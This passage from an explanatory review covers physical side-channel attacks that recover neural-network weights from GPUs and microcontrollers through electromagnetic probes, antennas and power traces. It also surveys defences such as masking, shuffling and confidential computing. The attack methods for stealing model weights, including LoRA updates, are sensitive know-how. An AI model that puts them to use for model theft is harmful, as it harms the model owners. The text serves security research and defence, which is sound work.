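The attacker takes the readings *tₓ* and *t_y* from two moments, adds them and squares the sum:

$$t_c = (t_x + t_y)^2$$

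He then correlates the result with the sum of the two predictions. Each moment leaks information by itself, unlike on a masked card, and he combines them only so that he needs fewer traces.

In the paper's best example, combining three moments ranked the correct value of a weight first after just over 10,000 traces. This result doesn't clearly show how much the combination helps, because the graphs for two and three moments come from different multiprocessors, and the team found that probe position still mattered most. In theory, simply adding two readings with unrelated inputs and equally strong, unrelated noise would not raise the correlation, because the noise would grow as much as the signal. The team chose the squared sum because it worked best in their experiments.

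Converting weights to 8 bits can also help an attacker before he measures anything. Software usually scales a group of weights so that the one furthest from zero lands at an end of the 8-bit range. If the attacker knows how the software forms its groups, he knows that each group contains an extreme value, but not which weight has it.

### Near field and far field

A probe beside the chip picks up the near field, which fades quickly with distance but can be measured close to one particular circuit. Further away, in the far field, only radio waves remain, and the signals from the whole device arrive mixed together. Engineers often place the boundary at a distance of

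$$R = \frac{2D^2}{\lambda}$$

where *D* is the size of the radiating object and λ is the wavelength.

Researchers had already attacked ciphers from the far field. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced Far Field EM Side-Channel Attack on AES*, refer to several such attacks and note that the attacker doesn't need to be close to the device. This matters for a desktop graphics card because its chip sits under a large heat sink. Removing the heat sink to make room for a probe could overheat the card and shut it down, and the owner would probably notice.

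*Kraken* therefore used an antenna to measure radiation from an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights. The card's core clock ran at 2,565 MHz, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 12 centimetres, and the chip is about 2.5 centimetres across. By the formula, the far field starts about 1 centimetre from the chip.

The authors warn that this may be wrong, because something other than the chip could be radiating. For example, if 30 centimetres of circuit board or cable acted as the antenna, the boundary would be about 1.5 metres away, beyond every position they tested. In either case, the attacker doesn't have to open the card.

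ModelSpy had measured the signal from the GPU's memory clock, which *Kraken* also found to be much stronger than the core clock's. *Kraken* still tuned its radio receiver to the core clock, which drives the arithmetic, because it was looking for traces of individual weights and expected to find them there. The receiver took 4 million readings a second, which is only one for about every 640 core clock cycles.

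### What the antenna detected and what it recovered

A language model runs once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it adds to its answer, and the team could count these runs directly in the traces. They could also see that larger batches of text took longer.

They then tested for leakage from the weights. At the start of each layer, Llama multiplies the numbers that represent the text by three weight matrices, called query, key and value. The team switched one weight in the query matrix between a fixed and a random value, as BarraCUDA had done on the Jetson, and found a difference in the signal after 300,000 traces. A second test found a difference for a weight in the key matrix with the antenna 25 centimetres away and no glass in between. These tests show that a single weight can affect the radio signal, but not that an attacker could work out its value.

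The team moved the antenna to 100 centimetres away, with a sheet of glass in between, and tried to recover one weight from each of the three matrices. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in all, and averaged the traces for each input. Each stored result depended on eight weights. The team assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth.

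| Matrix | Candidates ranked above the right one |
|---|---|
| Query | 0 |
| Key | 4 |
| Value | 11 |

The attack identified one weight outright and narrowed the other two to short lists. A random ranking would place about 2,550 candidates above the correct value on average, so these results are unlikely to be luck. But the paper presents these weights as examples and gives no success rate for a larger set. At 25 centimetres without glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at one metre.

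A real attacker would not know the other seven weights. *Kraken* proposes a way to recover a weight without knowing the others, if the attacker can keep their inputs fixed. The products of those weights and inputs then add up to one unknown 32-bit constant, which he can guess together with the weight he wants. That reduces the search from 128 bits to about 44, or 18 trillion combinations. This is still about 500 million times as many as BarraCUDA tried for each weight, and he would have to repeat the search for every weight.

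The attacker also can't easily keep those inputs fixed. A language model looks up each token in a table and gets a complete list of numbers, so he can't change one number without changing its neighbours. The authors suggest that he might force the values with a laser, which requires access to the chip, or attack the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. They describe the far-field attack as a proof of concept with no practical use so far.

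### Small updates to open models

Even if the attack became much faster, a billion weights would be too many for most thieves to recover. *Kraken* therefore points to a smaller target. Many companies download an open language model and adapt it to their own task, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A thief can download the same open model, so he needs to recover only what the company added.

LoRA leaves the original weight matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

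$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many. At BarraCUDA's five minutes per weight, analysing them would take one graphics card about 114 days. A model has many such matrices, but the company may have adapted only some of them.

How the company installs the update also matters. If the device stores *B* and *A* separately, the thief can attack them directly. Many companies instead add the product of the two to *W* in advance so that the model runs faster, which changes nearly all 4.2 million weights. Even then, the thief would need only eight suitable rows and eight suitable columns of the change to calculate the rest, apart from rounding errors.

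*Kraken* does not attempt to extract a LoRA update, and its antenna attack is far from capable of it. The paper notes that the same argument applies to a probe held next to the chip, where the attack needs far fewer traces.

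## Why weights are harder to recover than cryptographic keys

The attacks on GPUs recovered weights from at most two layers of a network. Horváth and colleagues expected that BarraCUDA would not need more traces for deeper layers, because it makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. In November 2026 Qaiss and colleagues tested this in a simulation and found that deeper layers were much harder to recover.

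### An attacker with perfect measurements

The simulated attacker had better measurements than any real attacker. At each multiplication he saw, without noise, either how many bits changed in the running total or the total's Hamming weight. He knew the architecture and had to recover every weight of a trained network in order, relying on his earlier guesses.

The main target had eight layers and about 550,000 weights. It sorted small colour photographs into ten categories with 84.45% accuracy. Its weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and for each one the attacker tried about the same candidates as in BarraCUDA.

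Under the same conditions, an attack on AES needs fewer than ten traces. The S-box turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs, so a wrong guess at a key byte gives the right Hamming weight only about one time in five. After seven messages, an attacker who rejects each guess at its first mismatch has about a 95% chance of having only the right key left.

Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover all of the network's weights exactly. Without noise, an attacker can rule out a wrong weight unless it predicts the same readings as the right one in every trace. Qaiss and colleagues attribute these ties to a lack of variety in the data and to how computers round fractions.

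### Less variety in deeper layers

A cipher mixes its data until every message looks random, whereas an image classifier discards the differences between pictures until little more than the category is left. The numbers in its deeper layers therefore vary less and less, and ReLU turns many of them into zeros. If a weight's input is zero for every picture, the weight never changes the neuron's sum, so no measurement can reveal it.

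The attacker can reduce errors by choosing suitable input images. Earlier experiments often used random pixels, which gave the most errors in nearly every layer. Real photographs gave fewer errors, especially in the deeper layers.

A kernel reuses its weights across the image, so an attacker can choose which position to attack. The input to a given weight may vary much more at one position than at another. Qaiss and colleagues picked the position with the most distinct inputs for each weight. On VGG-11, a standard network with 11 layers, their attack with 40,000 traces failed when it always used the same position and succeeded when it used the best one for each weight.

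BarraCUDA's target had random weights, which are a poor guide to the deep layers of a trained network. When the team simulated a network with random weights between −5 and 5, the values it computed grew until they were too large for the 16-bit format. With the smaller random weights that PyTorch uses by default, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards.

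### How rounding hides a weight

A 16-bit floating-point number has only ten bits for its fraction, so the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the numbers get larger. After 1.0 the next value is 1.0009765625, and after 8.0 it is 8.0078125. If the running total is 8.0 and the next product is 0.001 or 0.003, the chip rounds the sum to 8.0 in both cases.

The table shows what this means for an attacker who wants to know whether a weight is 0.1 or 0.3.

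| Input | New total if the weight is 0.1 | New total if the weight is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.0078125 | 8.03125 |
| 1 | 8.1015625 | 8.296875 |

With inputs around 0.01, an attacker can't tell the two candidate weights apart, however many traces he records. Larger inputs separate them, but he must also distinguish 0.1 from the nearest representable weights, which are about 0.00006 away. Even with inputs near 1, the resulting products differ by 1/128 of the gap between representable values near 8, so the rounded totals differ in only about one trace in 128.

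Qaiss and colleagues measured how often the right weight and an adjacent value led to the same total. Rounding in the multiplication alone caused this for about 25% of inputs. The rate was about 50% for a neuron's second weight and approached 100% for later weights, because the total tends to grow as the chip adds more products. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, it adds 2,048 products.

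### Ambiguous exponents and signs

Rounding in the addition doesn't affect a neuron's first weight, because the neuron's total starts at zero. But doubling this weight changes only the exponent of each product. When the team compared the correct weight with the most similar candidate that differed only in its exponent, the Hamming weights of the products differed by 0 or 1 in at least 98% of cases. Without noise, the attack could still tell the two candidates apart, but noise can easily hide such a small difference.

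Recovering weights is manageable on a low-noise chip. Fillo and colleagues recovered all 32 bits of one weight on a microcontroller in 99% of attempts with 171 traces, and in every attempt with 263 or more. Their conditions were favourable, because they targeted the first multiplication in the network and had built their templates from 50,000 traces of the same board.

An attacker may also recover a neuron's weights with every sign reversed. This error flips the sign bit of every running total, so the number of bits that change from one total to the next stays the same. The first product could reveal the correct signs, but only if some of the neuron's inputs are negative, and after ReLU none are.

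In the last layer, each neuron gives the score for one category, so a neuron recovered with its signs reversed gets that category consistently wrong. This happened in the simulation with 6,000 and 7,000 traces, and the copy's accuracy dropped sharply. An attacker can find the mistake with a few labelled pictures and reverse the signs again. In VGG-11, the same ambiguity affects the deeper layers. The attacker can check the signs there by attacking the next layer, since wrong signs produce wrong inputs to that layer and lower its correlations.

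### Copies that work with wrong weights

Unlike a copy of a cipher key, a copy of a network can contain many small errors and still work as well as the original. With the Hamming distance as the leakage model, the simulated attacker used 5,000 traces to obtain a copy of the eight-layer network about as accurate as the original. With the Hamming weight, which produces more ties, the attacker needed 20,000.

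| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

For ResNet-18, the attack still failed in the second-to-last layer after 200,000 traces. That attempt took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

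VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Within VGG-11, they needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. But the growth must slow after that, because doubling at every layer would require about 250,000 traces for the eleventh, and 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the network. The comparison between networks rests on three cases, and for ResNet-18 the team knows only that 200,000 traces are too few, so the evidence shows a steep rise with depth but doesn't establish its exact form.

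The copies work partly because rounding hides errors in the recovered weights, just as it hides the weights themselves. In one test, the team changed a single weight in a kernel of 576 weights to the adjacent value. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the later totals matched the originals. ReLU removes further errors, since a slightly wrong negative number still becomes zero. Convolutions, however, tend to spread errors because each output depends on many inputs.

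In Kocher's timing attack, the attacker could detect a wrong guess from errors in later predictions. A wrong weight often leaves the later totals unchanged, so the attacker can't tell that they need to go back.

### How much error a network tolerates

In their 2024 review of physical attacks, Horváth and colleagues were more pessimistic about how errors build up from layer to layer. They calculated that each value in the second layer of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, depends on 27 weights from the first, so independent errors in those weights would together have 27 times the variance of a single error.

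Researchers tested how errors in recovered weights affect accuracy by adding random errors to the weights of trained networks. To keep MobileNet's accuracy above 77.8%, the altered weights needed a correlation of at least 0.9994 with the originals. The researchers put the correlation achieved by the best existing attacks at 0.9975. Among three networks of the ResNet family, the deeper ones were more sensitive to errors. Sensitivity also depends on a network's design, since DenseNet-121, with 121 layers, stayed above 80% accuracy at a correlation of 0.997, while MobileNet, with 27 layers, needed 0.9995.

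The two results differ mainly because they concern different kinds of error. In the noise-free simulation, the values most easily confused with a weight are its closest neighbours, and rounding often removes the difference. The errors added in the review were random and spread throughout the network. A real attacker's measurements are noisy, so the resulting errors would probably be more like those in the review.

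### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added noise to the simulated measurements of the eight-layer network. When the noise had a standard deviation four times the effect of one changed bit, making a working copy required about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At eight times, it required about 400,000, and at sixteen times, 800,000 were not enough.

The noise level that reproduced BarraCUDA's results was 850 times the signal from one bit. On the smartcard that Messerges and colleagues measured in 1999, the noise was only slightly larger than the signal from one bit.

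At BarraCUDA's noise level, the team simulated an attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 with 12.24 million traces. The attack exactly recovered 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer, but only 5 of the 288 in the second (1.74%). With the same noise but under BarraCUDA's easier conditions, the recovery rates had been 86% and 76%. Some of the weights not recovered exactly may still be close, but the team concludes that an attack on the whole network would fail.

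The simulation also made the attack easier by not requiring the attacker to recover the four learned numbers per channel used in batch normalisation, a step that rescales numbers between layers in many networks. On the other hand, the attacker used only one position in the picture for each weight. *Kraken* combined several moments that depend on the same weight, so a better attack might need fewer traces. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better equipment and more traces alone will make it practical to recover whole networks. Recovering a whole network can mean recovering many layers, such as the 96 in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

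### What a thief can do with part of a network

A thief may not need the whole network. When the simulated attack reaches a layer it can't recover, the best guess no longer stands out from the others, so the thief knows where to stop. He can keep the layers before that point, give the rest new starting values, and train the network on his own pictures.

For all three networks, the team found that recovering more layers considerably reduced the number of labelled pictures needed for a copy to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. An attacker still has to collect pictures but avoids part of the cost of training a network from scratch.

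The recovered layers also help an attacker fool the original network with altered pictures. Pictures designed on a partial copy fooled the original more often than pictures designed on a network the attacker had trained himself, though the advantage shrank as he had to retrain more layers. With a working copy of the whole eight-layer network, he did about as well as with the exact weights.

Networks that use whole numbers may be easier to steal. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so two different weights give different totals whenever the input isn't zero. BarraCUDA also needed far fewer traces for 8-bit weights than for 16-bit ones.

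But the deep layers would still lack variety, and the attacker would still have to guess four 8-bit weights at once, as in BarraCUDA. Qaiss and colleagues did not test whole-number networks, so it is unclear whether such networks are easier to steal overall.

### Combining a probe with questions to the model

An attacker can also study a model's answers without measuring the hardware. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, compare this with finding a cipher's key by having a device encrypt chosen messages. The attacker looks for inputs at which ReLU switches a neuron on or off, because these inputs reveal the neuron's weights.

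The search is much harder if the model returns only a label, such as "dog", without a score. The leading attack for this case should scale well in theory, but Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that its running time is huge in practice. Some neurons also switch so rarely that the number of queries needed to find them grows exponentially with the network's depth, as Ito and colleagues showed.

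Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, use an electromagnetic probe to see directly whether a neuron is on. The attacker must know the architecture and be able to choose the inputs:

1. Try random inputs until the neuron is on for one and off for another.
2. Test the input halfway between them and keep the half in which the neuron switches. Repeat this until the two inputs almost coincide.
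3. At that point, the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias is zero, which gives one equation. Find enough such points and solve the equations for the weights.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs and switches at the points (0, 2) and (1, 4). If the first weight is 1, the equations give −0.5 for the second weight and 1 for the bias. Any multiple of these numbers also fits. The next layer's weights can compensate for the scale, so the attacker only needs the sign, which he can find when he attacks that layer.

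This method needs only one bit from each measurement, which is whether the input to a neuron's ReLU was positive or negative. On the microcontroller that Coqueret and colleagues tested, the software computes ReLU with a 32-bit mask that is all ones for a positive number and all zeros for a negative one, so the two cases differ in all 32 bits. The team sorted the traces into two groups automatically, without a practice device, and tested the method on 12 neurons. One trace gave the right sign 85.9% of the time. A majority vote over 7 traces raised this to 99%, and 13 traces raised it to 99.9%.

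The researchers then reconstructed a network with 1.7 million parameters, and the copy gave the same answer as the original for 93.2% of 10,000 test pictures. Their copy of a shortened MobileNet with 5,234 parameters agreed with the original 88.4% of the time, compared with 21.1% for a network trained on the same inputs and outputs without the probe's information.

Errors also grew with depth in the shortened MobileNet, where the largest error in any weight rose from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. But most of the disagreement between the copy and the original came from the final layer, which has no ReLU to observe, so the team had to train it from the original model's outputs. When the copy used the original's final layer, the two agreed 99.56% of the time.

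These reconstructions assume that the attacker always reads a neuron's state correctly from one trace. Finding one switching point takes about 40 readings, and a single mistake can spoil the result. At 85.9% accuracy per reading, 0.2% of the switching points would be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, 96.1% would be correct, but each reading would take 13 traces. The largest network required about 67 million queries even with perfect readings, so at 13 traces each, a real attack would need nearly 900 million traces. An attack on the shortened MobileNet would need about 5 million traces, fewer than BarraCUDA collected for its first 12 numbers. That comparison favours the microcontroller because a GPU applies ReLU to many neurons at once.

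## Defences for chips that run neural networks

A smartcard encrypts only a little data in each transaction, so its maker can accept a defence that makes encryption several times slower. A neural network may perform millions of multiplications to process one picture, and in a camera or a car it has to keep up with live video. Designers have therefore had to consider how much each smartcard defence slows a neural network, as well as whether the defence works.

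### Masking the sums

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) described the first masked circuit for running a neural network. The circuit ran on an FPGA, and its network recognised handwritten digits using three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, with every weight either +1 or −1. With the masking switched off, a correlation attack succeeded after 200 traces.

The circuit splits each input pixel *a* into two shares, a random number *r* and the difference *a* − *r*, and processes them separately. It does not split the weights. As with blinding in RSA, an attacker who doesn't know *r* can't predict the running totals.

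Weighted sums are easy to mask because the circuit can add up each set of shares separately.

| | First input | Second input | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 | |
| Pixel | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Random share | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| Other share | 70 | −20 | 90 |

The two share sums, −40 and 90, add up to the correct result, 50.

The activation function is harder to mask. In this network it outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. Neither share, −40 or 90, is enough to determine the sign of the sum, and adding them would expose the number that the masking is supposed to hide. Dubey and colleagues therefore built a chain of 19 small lookup tables that adds the shares bit by bit and hides each carry with a fresh random bit. The last carry gives the sign in masked form, which the circuit then has to convert back into shares that the next layer can add.

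Masked neural networks also leak in a way that masked ciphers don't. Ciphers usually subtract with wraparound, so 50 − 70 gives 236 in eight bits. In a neural network the result is −20, and its sign reveals something about the pixel. The pixel minus its random mask is positive about 75% of the time if the pixel is brighter than 128, and only about 25% of the time if it is darker. The team computed the sign bit in balanced two-wire logic to hide this leak, but a statistical test still detected it after about 40,000 traces.

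With the masking on, the ordinary attack failed even with 100,000 traces. A second-order attack succeeded with about 3,700, on a board with little noise. The protected circuit took 7,248 clock cycles per picture instead of 3,192 and used 55,508 of the FPGA's lookup tables instead of 20,296. That is 2.3 times the time and 2.7 times the logic. (The paper's abstract gives 2.8 times the latency and 2.3 times the area, so it seems to have swapped the two.)

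### Masking everything

A year later the same team masked the whole network, including the sign bit. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *BoMaNet*, split every value by exclusive-or, as masked ciphers do, and built the additions out of single gates. When a circuit adds two bits *a* and *b* and an incoming carry *c*, the outgoing carry is

$$C = (a \cdot b) \oplus (b \cdot c) \oplus (c \cdot a)$$

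As in the circuits of Ishai and colleagues, the AND operations are the hardest to mask. Each of the three needs a special gate and fresh random bits. If a signal reaches a gate before the random bit that should hide it, the gate briefly computes an unmasked value, so the team added registers to make the signals arrive together.

A leakage test (TVLA) detected no leakage in 2 million traces. The masked circuit took up 5.9 times the area of the unprotected version but only 3.5% more time. However, the unprotected version was already slow. It had a single adder and needed 2.8 million cycles per picture, nearly 900 times as many as the unprotected *MaskedNet* circuit.

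Both designs also avoid the part of larger networks that takes the most circuitry to mask. Multiplying by a weight of +1 or −1 only keeps or reverses a sign, whereas 8-bit or 16-bit weights need multipliers, which contain many more AND gates. If masking made a GPU's arithmetic units six times as large, a chip of the same size would fit only a sixth as many.

### Shuffling the multiplications

A defence with lower overhead is to randomise the order of the calculations. A neuron's sum is the same whichever product the chip adds first, so the chip can pick a new order for every run. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) adds this defence to Ibex, an open-source processor for small devices. Shuffling hundreds of steps at once would need a lot of circuitry, so the modified processor starts at a random place in the list of steps and shuffles them in blocks of four or eight.

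The test used a sum of 16 products, which is hard to protect by shuffling because it is so short. On the unmodified processor, each weight took between 22 and about 1,100 traces to recover. On the modified one, an attacker relying on their own earlier results recovered only the first weight, even with a million traces. That weight took about 50,000 traces with blocks of four and 5,238 with blocks of eight. An attacker who already knew the preceding weights could recover ten of the 16 weights with blocks of four and four with blocks of eight. The last weight always leaks to such an attacker because the final total doesn't depend on the order.

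The change needed only 4% to 6% more lookup tables and almost no extra time. An earlier design, ShuffleV, shuffled the processor's instructions and slowed it by 14% to 42%.

Narkthong and Xu's failed attacks targeted the running total, which shuffling disturbs most. Their processor multiplies and adds in separate instructions, so an attacker could instead target the product of one weight and one input, which is the same in any order. He could add up the readings from all 16 moments when that product might be computed, as attackers do with shuffled smartcards, and would then need roughly 16 times as many traces as without shuffling. For a layer with several hundred inputs, the factor would be several hundred, which is useful protection but much less than the failed attacks suggest. The shuffling program may also leak the order. *Make Shuffling Great Again*, a 2025 paper, proposes a version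 of the program that resists side-channel attacks.

### A defence that revealed its own secret

MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, skips some multiplications at random. Most pictures contain pixels that hardly affect the network's answer, such as those in the corners. In the first layer, the chip always processes the important pixels but skips a different random selection of the others each time. This misaligns the traces, and the attacker no longer knows which products are in the running total.

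Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues broke this defence in *Double Strike* (2026) with a method from the 1990s. The program first checks whether a pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. The three possible outcomes take different paths through the code, so their power traces differ in length and shape. An attacker can label each step in a trace by its pattern, extract the multiplications for important pixels, align them and run an ordinary correlation attack.

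The team attacked the first eight weights of each neuron on a small ARM microcontroller and recovered 96% of the important ones. They wrote the protected program themselves from the published description because Ding's team had not released its code. A different program might hide the branches better, but Casalino and colleagues argue that the attack can be adapted even to a version without branches, because the chip still processes important and unimportant pixels differently.

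### Protecting chips already on sale

None of these defences helps someone who has bought a finished accelerator and can't change its circuits or instructions. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, changed the network instead. They trained several versions of each layer, each with different weights, so that any combination works. For every run, the program picks one version of each layer at random, so the attacker's measurements mix several sets of weights.

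The defence targets Google's Edge TPU, which can't run just one of several alternatives. For convolutional layers, it therefore computes every version, multiplies the chosen result by 1 and the others by 0, and adds them up. Using three versions of each of the first two layers of an EfficientNet raised the running time from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

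In a small network with two versions of each layer, the highest *t* value in the second layer fell from 312 to 101. In the first layer it fell only from 155 to 152, which the team attributes to leakage from the input itself. All these values are far above the usual limit of 4.5. Since *t* grows with the square root of the number of traces, the drop in the second layer means that an attacker needs about ten times as many traces to see the leak equally clearly.

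With eight versions of the network trained to be as different as possible, most of the second layer's test values fell below the leakage threshold of 4.5, but this test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000. With 100,000, the same leaks would produce values more than twice as high. The defence makes an attack harder, but leakage tests don't show how many weights a determined attacker would still recover.

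Kurian and colleagues consider shuffling unsuitable for GPUs and TPUs because these chips do so much work in parallel, but Horváth and colleagues recommend it in *BarraCUDA*. On the GPU they attacked, each thread still added its products one after another, so software could in principle change the order. A Tensor Core combines many products in one instruction, which leaves less to shuffle.

### Small changes and metal boxes

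Horváth and colleagues also suggest starting each running total with the neuron's bias instead of adding it at the end, which adds almost no overhead. Their attack relied on the total starting at zero. With this change, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations for 16-bit numbers from 65,536 to about 4 billion. However, this larger search would be needed only once per kernel, and the change doesn't work with 8-bit weights because the software stores the bias in a different format.

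They also mention shielding and added noise but don't measure either. Heat is a problem when shielding a powerful GPU, as it was for Bell's engineers with their cipher machine in the 1940s. The server GPUs in a recent benchmark by Nvidia had a power limit of 1,100 watts each, and a metal enclosure has to let that heat out.

To hide a network's architecture, designers can add dummy memory accesses or rearrange the work so that the boundaries between layers are harder to see. Some accelerators already leak less than a microcontroller. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dedicated circuit can compute ReLU in a fixed number of cycles, so its timing doesn't depend on the data. An attacker can still see the total time for each layer.

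### What Nvidia promises

When *BarraCUDA* reported its attack, Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. A hospital or a data centre can keep outsiders away from its chips, but a company that sells drones can't, because the attackers might be its own customers. Even in a locked room, a chip may not be safe, since ModelSpy recovered architectures through a wall and *Kraken* detected traces of individual weights through glass.

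For data centres, Nvidia sells confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the company that runs the servers. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU uses a built-in key to prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. The GPU then agrees on an encryption key with the customer's virtual machine, and all data sent between the two is encrypted. In Nvidia's benchmark, a large language model ran about 4% slower in several settings.

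This blocks some earlier attacks. The customer gets whole GPUs, so no one else's program can take turns on them and time the customer's. The GPU also switches off its performance counters, which Naghibijouybari and colleagues had used for spying.

Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as a device inserted into a connection to record the data passing through, but explicitly exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Their section on side channels covers remote management, debugging ports and performance counters, but not power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. The GPU has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them, so encrypting the connections does not stop a probe above the chip from measuring its radiation. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises protection "even from the host infrastructure provider", and a customer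 who reads only that page might expect more protection than the technical document offers.

Independent researchers have begun to test the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, from 2025, describes Nvidia's public information as fragmented and incomplete, and notes that only one component, the driver's kernel module, is open source. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, reports that the driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the GPU but not the data that organise the message queue. An attacker who can read the server's memory can therefore find the queue and monitor it. This weakness is in how the system moves data, and it doesn't show whether someone with an antenna or a probe could recover a model from a GPU in confidential mode.

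### Who needs protection

Makers of cameras, drones and other small devices that customers take home have the most reason to worry about side-channel attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues note that such devices often have little spare processing power, little protection against tampering and a tight budget, so masking is least practical for them. Shuffling suits them better. Makers can also concentrate their defences on the early layers, because most attacks on weights have to start there.

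A data centre holds more valuable models, but a thief has easier ways to get them than measuring radiation. The best attack on a GPU's radiation has recovered two layers, and Horváth and colleagues expect an attack on a large GPU to need a search for each active multiprocessor and perhaps several probes at once. Lee and colleagues point out that the main processor passes the model to the accelerator, so an attacker who takes over the operating system can potentially read the model without attacking the accelerator. Servers also have a small management computer through which technicians can log in and control the whole machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the effects could be "catastrophic" if an attacker gained this access. A thief who logs in with a stolen password can copy every weight exactly.

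Companies that run large models should therefore secure their accounts, software and staff access first, and avoid sharing GPUs with strangers. Confidential computing helps with this. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs discuss it as a way to keep both the model and the user's data secret.

The argument for working on side channels now is that hardware is hard to repair, as Xilinx and Infineon found after selling chips that leaked. A camera or car sold this year may still be in use in ten years, when attackers will have better methods. Chip designers can cheaply add shuffling or a good source of random numbers while they are still designing a processor. But nobody has yet shown that a large accelerator can be fully masked at a price a manufacturer would be likely to pay.
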